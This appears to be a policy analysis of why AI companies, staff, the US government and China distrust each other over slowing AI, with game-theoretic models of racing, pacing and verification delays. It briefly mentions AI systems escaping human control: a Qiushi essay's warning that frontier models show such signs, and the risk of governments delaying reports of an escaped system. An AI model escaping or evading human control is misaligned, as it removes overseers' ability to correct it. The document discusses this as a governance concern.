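Companies need the government's help to coordinate, but Anthropic's experience gives them reason to fear the government. Early in 2026 the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. Employees of Google and OpenAI then organised a petition called "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Lee (2026), it accused the Pentagon of threatening to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to adapt its model to military needs, and of threatening to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused.

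The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time, so each company had to consider what its refusal would achieve if another one accepted. This helps explain the petition's title. But when Lee wrote, the petition had only 223 verified signatures, 176 of them from Google, which had about 187,000 employees. The companies' leaders could learn very little from it about what their rivals would do.

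The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

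The government argued that a supplier that can influence how its model behaves could interfere with something the armed forces depend on, and the majority of the appeals court agreed. This is a serious argument, since few governments would let a private company decide which orders its equipment will follow. But other companies still saw the government punish a competitor that had insisted on limits for ethical reasons.

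The government then punished the same company, Anthropic, for limits that seemed too weak. In June the White House banned two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that officials had to rely on export-control law because the US has no safety law specific to AI. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they make it hard for a company to predict what the government will reward.

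Fear of a government penalty means a company needs more trust in its rival before it will hold back. Suppose, in the running example, that the government takes 1 from any company that holds back, whatever its rival does. A company that holds back then gets 3 if its rival does the same and −1 if the rival races, while the payoffs for racing remain 3 and 2. The trust threshold rises from 67% to 100%, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Even a 50% chance of the penalty would raise the threshold to 83%. The Pentagon dispute concerned the use of a model, and a company that only slowed its research might not provoke a similar response. But it can't be sure, at least while the president describes AI as a race that the country must win.

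### Why staff distrust management

Employees see what outsiders cannot, so rivals, officials and the public take their complaints seriously. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over claims that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied misconduct in an open letter a week later, and OpenAI defended its decision the following day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

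Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

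Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI did not publish its findings. Balesni evidently did share material, and the dispute is over whether it was sensitive and whether the rules allowed it. Companies have good reason to protect their secrets from competitors. But people who negotiate safety commitments between companies have to tell each other something about how their systems work, and unclear rules about what they may say put them at risk.

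The three also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That fear can weaken an agreement between companies. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI will secretly break a joint limit, and an 80% chance that someone on its staff would speak out if it did. If nobody speaks out, and honest companies never face false accusations, the rival's estimate that OpenAI is cheating falls to about 5%. If frightened employees would speak out only 20% of the time, silence lowers the estimate only to about 17%. The rival's trust in OpenAI is then 83% instead of 95%. Each company needed about 92% trust in each of the others in the earlier example of a six-company pact that a single racer could ruin, so this difference alone could decide whether the pact survives.

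Other employees, including Coxon, have resigned. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, did so by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* from Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. People who resign over safety are not a random sample of the staff, and those who think their employer is careful have little reason to announce it. The resignations are better evidence that serious disagreement exists inside the companies than that most employees share the concerns of those who left.

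Officials suspect the dissenters in turn. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sacks and others accused Coxon of coordinating with non-profit groups that favour government controls. Coxon said he had acted alone. If he had worked with such groups, his warning could still be true, but people who already dislike those groups would have a reason to ignore it.

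### Why the public trusts neither side

Most Americans doubt both the companies developing AI and the government that is supposed to restrain them. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the general public, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none that the government would regulate it effectively. Most of the experts shared these doubts, at 55% and 53% respectively. More than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

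These surveys came before the Hugging Face incident and the warnings of 2026, so they show that the distrust already existed but not how those events changed opinion. The distrust also explains why the government and companies cannot easily vouch for each other. A government certificate will not reassure people who think the government is incompetent, nor will a company's promise reassure those who think the company is reckless.

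Voters can act on their suspicion of AI more easily against a data centre than against an algorithm. In November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. But opponents also complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are poor evidence of how many people fear losing control of AI.

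The European Union appears to be more widely trusted. In another Pew survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Several of the countries were EU members, which probably raised the EU's figure. The survey measured general confidence in EU regulation, not whether the rules work. Still, the results suggest that many people abroad would doubt an American promise about AI.

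### How distrust at home weakens promises abroad

A foreign government considering an American promise to hold back has to judge whether the president is sincere, whether American companies will comply, and whether the next administration will keep the policy. Suppose it gives each a 90% chance and treats the three as independent. The promise then has about a 73% chance of holding, above the 67% that the running example requires. If each chance is 85%, no single part of the promise looks especially weak, but its overall chance of holding falls to about 61% and the foreign government does better to race.

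Each part is open to doubt. Trump called the companies' concerns a hoax on 14 September and brokered the White House Accord later that month. Soon after taking office, he had revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight, so foreign governments know that a later president could revoke his orders too. The companies' obligations are mostly voluntary. An order Trump signed in June let them decide whether the government should review their new models, and Congress, divided over AI, had not attempted a comprehensive law.

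American companies can promise each other little without a credible international agreement. A president who can't get the companies to cooperate has less to offer in negotiating one, and the companies have less reason to cooperate if they expect the negotiations to fail.

Open quarrels do help foreign governments in one way, by making it hard for a country to break a promise in secret. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident, employees resigned in public, and Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court. When companies, staff and judges watch each other this closely, a foreign government may learn of an American violation sooner than it would if they trusted each other and kept quiet.

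## Why do the United States and China distrust each other over AI?

Each government suspects the other of caring more about leading in AI than about making it safe. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump dismissed the fears behind it as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. China's leadership and state-backed media responded to the same warning by accusing Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Two weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI.

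### Why Washington distrusts Beijing

The oldest American worry is that China will use AI for military purposes. When the US Commerce Department first broadly limited chip sales to China in October 2022, it argued that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the recent AI diplomacy with China, raised a newer worry in November 2026, saying that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. He said the best defence was for American companies to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, slowing AI development makes the United States less secure even if it prevents accidents, and friendlier relations with China would not change this.

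The second complaint is about copying. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, and the same defense appears in that month's letter supporting open-weight models. The dispute is therefore mostly about the scale of the distillation and whose terms of service Chinese developers are breaking.

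People also disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The answer affects how risky a slowdown would be for the United States. A developer that mainly copies will struggle to get far ahead of the models it copies, so if the official is right, Chinese progress should slow when American progress does. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research, they could overtake American companies that held back.

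American sceptics also doubt that Beijing would keep a promise. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, advised treating the September summit as a "maintenance check" on what China had promised in May. In 2015, Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. A year later, the security firm FireEye found that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen, but the fall had begun before the agreement. In 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, accused China of violating the agreement.

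### Why Beijing distrusts Washington

China objects to the chip controls and to American blacklists of its companies. The best-known blacklist is the Entity List, which bars sales of specified American technology to listed companies without a licence. The Commerce Department added the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019 and several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime, that October.

Chinese officials who think these measures are meant to hold their country back can quote Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Amodei's plan also gives them grounds for suspicion, because it would slow American companies only as far as their lead allows. A Chinese reader can fairly conclude that it would keep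 China in second place.

Even safety talks arouse suspicion. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced. The 中国经济网 commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), whose title calls for the healthy and orderly development of AI worldwide, welcomed the dialogue but warned that technology and trade barriers leave less room for cooperation.

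If Washington wanted talks only to slow China down, it would refuse any limit on its own companies. Whether it would refuse is untested, because neither government has publicly offered the other a limit on how fast its own companies develop AI.

### How chip controls look from each side

An American official can defend chip controls as insurance, because if China breaks an agreement, it will have fewer chips to race with. A Chinese official sees the same controls as an attempt to win the race before anyone has agreed to stop. This is the security dilemma, and the running example can show how it might end an agreement that would otherwise hold.

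Suppose the United States and China each think there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back. That is above the 67% threshold at which holding back becomes worthwhile, so both do. If the United States then restricts China's supply of chips, it has less to fear from holding back alone, because China can no longer race as fast. If the US payoff in that case rises from 0 to 1, the US threshold falls to 50%. But a joint slowdown is now less attractive to China, which would spend it further behind. If China's payoff from joint restraint falls from 4 to 3.5, its threshold rises to 80%. China's 70% estimate is now below its threshold, so it races, even though the United States has become more willing to hold back.

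This leaves out the main argument for the controls, that B also gains less from racing if it has fewer chips. Suppose B's payoff for racing alone falls from 3 to 2.5 and its payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1.5. B's threshold is then 60%, lower than before A imposed the controls. Whether the controls help or hurt therefore depends on how much they slow China down.

Bessent thinks the export controls slow China a great deal. He said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He also said its chip industry was "probably many years behind". The Chinese commentators whom Asia Times describes expect the controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Both could be right, since a shortage can slow a country for several years and also give it a reason to build factories. The controls might then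 make China more willing to negotiate now and less willing later.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that falls far enough behind may race even if it is certain that the frontrunner will pause. Controls that widen the gap could therefore push China to a point where no reassurance from Washington would persuade it to hold back.

The controls are also hard to trade away. In May the two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade, which would cover "non-sensitive goods". CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that this category seems to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls. If so, the United States cannot use the trade talks to offer China the concession it probably wants most in return for a limit on AI.

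### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The idea of official talks dates from a meeting between Xi and President Biden in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to talks between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The White House had not formally announced anything by then, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

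The Washington summit of September 2026 produced the clearest commitments. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

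| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump and Bessent informally confirmed talks on AI | The foreign ministry announced talks between the governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for incidents | An "AI" dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for incidents |
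| Shenzhen, November | Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Xi called for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

None of these statements is a treaty. The September texts commit the two governments to talk and to set up a channel, but the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Either government could withdraw without breaking a legal obligation, and it would lose only any benefits of the talks and of a reputation for keeping its word.

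The United States and China published almost identical texts in September, but used different names for the technology. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text still used "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people, so a limit on "super intelligence" could cover almost every AI product or none that exists yet.

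### What Shenzhen added

Reports of the Shenzhen summit are harder to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reports that Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. If this report is right, Trump had softened his position. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

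The official Chinese account contains no such phrase. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI safety. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but for relations between the two countries in general. In this account, Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy among the areas for closer cooperation.

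The Chinese account also doesn't mention military decisions. The report of a pledge on them comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the day after the meeting. China may have made the pledge and left it out of a short summary. But if an American official later accused China of breaking it, the official would have no published Chinese text to quote.

Bessent also described the pledge in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. "Involved" would also need a definition, since it could mean anything from choosing each target to switching the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side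 has explained how the pledge will work.

Even a vague pledge may hold if both armed forces already want to keep humans in charge, and few commanders want a machine to start a war on its own. The pledge would be most likely to fail in a fast-moving conflict, when the side that waited for human approval could lose. China also has reason to doubt that the United States would keep its word, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon refused to promise Anthropic that it would not use Claude in autonomous weapons.

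Washington also tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules covered advanced chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Officials may have scheduled the rules without considering the summit, but that hardly mattered to the Chinese commentators who had correctly predicted in September that controls would tighten despite the talks.

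### Has the dialogue met?

The two governments have discussed AI, but there is no public record of the session they promised for November. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before the September summit. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two sides. That would explain why Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which announced the new dialogue on 26 September, already referred to a "next round".

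According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, in which the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models. Five days after Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still listed the dialogue session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. The presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, but that could not replace a meeting of specialists to compare how they test models.

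玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), from an account linked to Chinese state media, sets out three possible topics for the November session. The first is a common definition of "major risk" and of a serious loss of control. The second is the incident channel, including which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. The third is a larger role for other countries.

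The second topic is urgent because the channel is still mostly a plan. Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Seven weeks later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

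A working channel could help even if it imposed no limits on AI. In an earlier example, a peaceful party's precautions looked like racing 10% of the time, and its rival responded by racing. If the parties could clear up half of those false alarms with a call, they would prevent half of the mistaken races. This works only if a party that really is racing cannot give the same explanation and be believed. Each government also has a reason to delay bad news, because alerting a rival to an escaped AI system reveals that the system exists and that its owner has lost control of it.

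### Do the two governments fear the same thing?

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

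The essay is better evidence of real concern than a remark to foreign reporters, because Qiushi's main readers are party officials. But it doesn't commit China to anything, and the journal's editors know that foreign analysts read it too. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026) reports that on 3 November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If the government enforces those standards against China's leading companies, that will be better evidence of its priorities than the essay is.

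Greater fear of an AI disaster can help turn the race into an assurance game, but only if Washington shares Beijing's fear. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if two states are evenly matched and China thinks a disaster would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good, China needs only 20% trust in the United States to hold back. But if the United States thinks a disaster would be only as bad as a win would be good, it races whatever China does. China can work this out, so its trust falls to zero and it races too. China would hold back against a rival that was certain to race only if it thought a disaster was about nine times as bad as a win was good.

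Trump's view is hard to establish because he agreed to a dialogue on the risks less than two weeks after calling them a hoax. In Shenzhen he said superintelligence strongly interested both leaders, which could refer to its dangers or its profits. Bessent has been more consistent. He wants the two countries to manage shared risks while they compete for supremacy, and he sees the American lead as a form of protection. The two governments agree that people should control AI, but this does not mean that either would prefer joint restraint to a lead. They might still reach narrow agreements on incidents or weapons, where neither would lose its competitive position by showing restraint.

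### Would a deal between two countries be enough?

The two governments also disagree about whether other countries should help write the rules. Asked in September whether the new dialogue reflected the American approach more than the Chinese one, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to Washington (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, "China's foreign ministry on the US-China AI dialogue", 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The United States had also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

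Each government's position serves its own interests. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South, and could expect their support at the United Nations. The United States has the leading AI companies, so it has more to lose from rules that other countries write. This dispute over terms could block a wider agreement even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other.

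An agreement between the United States and China could remove much of the danger at first, because no other country is close to them in frontier AI. It would offer less protection over a long pause as outsiders caught up, which would happen faster if they could copy the leaders' models through distillation or download capable open-weight ones.

Middle powers, states with influence but without the resources of the two leaders, also control things an agreement would depend on. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest ones. Other countries host the data centres that Washington added to its chip rules in November. If the United States and China limited training at home but nobody limited it in those data centres, a company could move its work there. The agreement would then need the host governments'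 cooperation, and each additional host able to undermine it would mean that every party had to trust the others more.

Those governments may hesitate to help, because a limit that the United States and China negotiated alone could look to them like a way to keep both leaders ahead of everyone else. Smaller American companies similarly suspected the four largest of protecting their own position. Including those governments in the negotiations would give them a reason to enforce the result, but the agreement would then have to satisfy more parties.

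## Can rivals keep each other in check over time without an enforcer?

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating themselves by refusing to cooperate afterwards. In the running example, a prisoner's dilemma, a party that races while its rival holds back gets 5 instead of 4. If the rival then races in every later round, the cheater gets 2 a round instead of 4, so it gains 1 once and loses 2 in every round after that.

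In a strategy game theorists call grim trigger, each party holds back until its rival races, then races forever. This threat works only if the later rounds matter enough. If there is a fixed chance after each round that the two parties will meet again, cheating doesn't pay as long as that chance is at least one in three.

If the chance of another round is 90%, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and A can expect these total payoffs:

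| | B uses grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| A uses grim trigger | 40 | 18 |
| A always races | 23 | 20 |

This is an assurance game. In a single round, holding back was not worthwhile for A however much it trusted B. With repeated rounds, A should start by holding back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that B will do the same. If the chance of another round were only 50%, A would need to think B was at least 67% likely to hold back.

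Mutual racing is still an equilibrium when the game is repeated, though. If B always races, A does best to race too. Patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, and many of those patterns are poor.

Under grim trigger, a single false alarm also ends cooperation for good. A could instead respond to cheating by racing for one round and then holding back again. This lowers a cheat's payoff in the next round by 2, which is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

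### When there may be no next round

A side that cheats might gain such a large lead in AI that its rival could no longer punish it. Suppose the chance of another round is still 90%, but racing alone for one round may produce a permanent lead worth 100 in total. If the chance of such a lead is above about 21%, A can expect more from cheating than the 40 it can expect from lasting cooperation.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include this kind of prize in the basic model of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Exactly one of two countries develops artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and gains an advantage from being first. In this model, countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage exceeds the perceived risks of rushing. When the risks are larger, countries may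 still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A lead is less likely to be permanent if followers can copy the leader's models, as American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing, and the threat of punishment is then more effective.

If cheating leads to a disaster that nobody survives, nobody will be left to punish the cheat. The punishment is also dangerous, because it consists of racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country that agree to pause AI development, each ready to restart if it catches the other cheating. In one version, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a three-year pause that both countries respect. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, even after it catches the follower cheating, so its threat does not deter the follower. Safety research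 during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after about six months the threat becomes credible.

These risks come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements, but the logic is general. The threat of a race deters cheating only if a race is bad enough to fear, but not so bad that the side that was cheated would refuse to start one.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can see the other's progress and can, at any time, choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).

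Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, also advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters happen, stays the same or rises as capability moves further above the safety level.

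A firm's profit rises by α for each unit it adds to its own capability and falls by β for each unit its rival adds. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate of r.

Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with safety both advance at speed g, so they stay level with safety and run no risk. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it.

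The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the safety line worth the same as under the actual hazard. Their main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | Possible outcomes | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
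| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, not on how the firms reached them. In the bottom row, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, but firms that start far above the safety line may still race.

The lower cutoff is the profit both firms give up by pacing together. Pacing slows their progress by 1 − g, and each unit of joint progress would have raised their profits by α − β. If the hazard is smaller than the profit they give up, they earn more by racing.

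The upper cutoff is what a leader gives up by slowing alone. The leader also advances more slowly by 1 − g, but its rival keeps advancing, so the leader loses the full α on each unit. When the danger falls between the cutoffs, slowing down to avoid it is worthwhile if both rivals do so, but not if the leader does so alone.

### Why the leader doesn't slow down first

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with r = 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firms start level on the safety line, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4 to each, per unit of initial profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − α + β + 0.9), or about 0.345. Each firm would therefore earn about 16% more if both paced, but pacing and racing are both equilibria.

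Suppose one firm has a small lead. Its capability is 0.2, exactly on the safety line, and its rival's is 0.1. If the leader slows to the speed of safety while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race as well. It has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its total payoff is 0.3396. Racing from the start would have given it 0.3448, so against this rival it prefers to race.

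If the rival starts pacing as soon as it catches up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader, by the paper's formulas. The leader risks losing 0.005 to gain 0.025, so it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join it. That threshold is low because the rival catches up quickly and the leader can see at once whether the rival has slowed. But a leader that is sure its rival will keep racing still races, so both firms can miss an outcome they both prefer.

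A coordination failure can occur in this middle region. Below the lower cutoff, the firms are in a deadlock because both prefer the race. The rest of society may disagree, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival were certain to keep racing.

Faster safety research can move firms from one region to another, because they then give up less speed by keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and α and β stay the same, only racing is possible when g is below 0.1, and only pacing when g is above 0.55. A government that doubled g from 0.3 to 0.6 would remove the racing equilibrium without improving trust between the firms. But if the hazard starts at zero on the safety line and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium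 even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### What pacing asks of the leader

The leader has to let its rival catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the formulas imply that a leader on the safety line will wait only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, it prefers to race even if it is certain that the rival would join it in pacing. Pacing in this model therefore resembles a rising ceiling on capability more than a speed limit.

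*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. This bargain needs no outside enforcer if the leader can stop sharing when the laggard breaks it.

Pacing also becomes less attractive the longer a race has lasted. Even during a pause, capability above the safety line remains dangerous until safety catches up. With the same constant hazard, two evenly matched firms prefer to keep racing once they are more than about 0.06 above the line. If they start on the line, racing takes them that far in about 0.12 units of time. Firms that agree in principle to slow down but delay may therefore find that neither wants to any more.

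### The threat of a permanent race

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to the whole history of play, which makes grim trigger possible. Under this strategy, both firms pace, but if either one races, both race from then on. If the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as a joint race, however far they have advanced. For the profits in the example, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. The threat therefore cannot make firms pace if they would earn more from a joint race.

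The threat to race is credible because a firm does best to race when its rival is racing. Carrying it out would be terrible for both firms, since at a constant hazard of 0.9 a disaster would come after about 1.1 units of time on average. Soon after one firm starts racing, both would still earn more by returning to pacing, so a firm that expected to be forgiven would have less reason not to cheat.

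Concern for survival can give firms a little protection even without a threat. If safety advances more than half as fast as firms can, and firms discount future profits heavily enough, a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this to cap the probability of disaster by any given date. The cap holds in every equilibrium that starts with both firms on the safety line.

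Repeated dealings can also support unsafe cooperation. In the middle region, if the firms are patient enough, taking turns can be an equilibrium: one races while the other waits, and then they switch. Each waits its turn because breaking the pattern would start an endless race. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

### How soon must a rival's progress become visible?

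Firms in the basic setup see each other's progress immediately. AI companies often use a model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals then see only deployed models, and only those models earn profits or create risk.

A firm that abandons pacing can then race unseen for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but it never closes the gap. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more profitable. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every delay, and the chances of pacing depend on the hazard:

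- Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is.
- Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if L is no longer than a limit, L*. This result requires that the hazard always stay below the upper cutoff.
- At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

The limit is the delay at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. Keep α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and let the hazard be a constant 0.9 above the safety line. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the formula for the cheat's payoff gives

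(1 − x)/2.4 + x/2.9 = 0.4, where x = e^(−2.4L).

The first term is the cheat's profit while it races unseen, and the second is its profit after the rival responds. The solution is x = 0.232, so L* is about 0.61 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh do not report this figure, which is calculated from their formula. Their example with an effective hazard of 0.9 has a hazard that keeps rising, so this result does not apply to it.

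The same calculation for other constant hazards shows how sensitive the limit is:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives (L*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Near the lower cutoff, pacing is barely better than racing, so a firm gains more from even a brief hidden advance than it loses from the punishment. Firms that consider the danger moderate therefore need to see each other's progress much sooner than firms that consider it severe.

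These numbers can't be converted directly into months, because the model's unit of time has no set length. If one unit were a year, L* at a hazard of 0.9 would be about seven months, but the firms would be discounting their profits at an unrealistic 300% a year. If one unit were ten years, L* would be about six years, with a discount rate of 30% a year and a hazard of 9% a year. The model shows that a limit exists, but companies would have to measure the other quantities to know how long it is.

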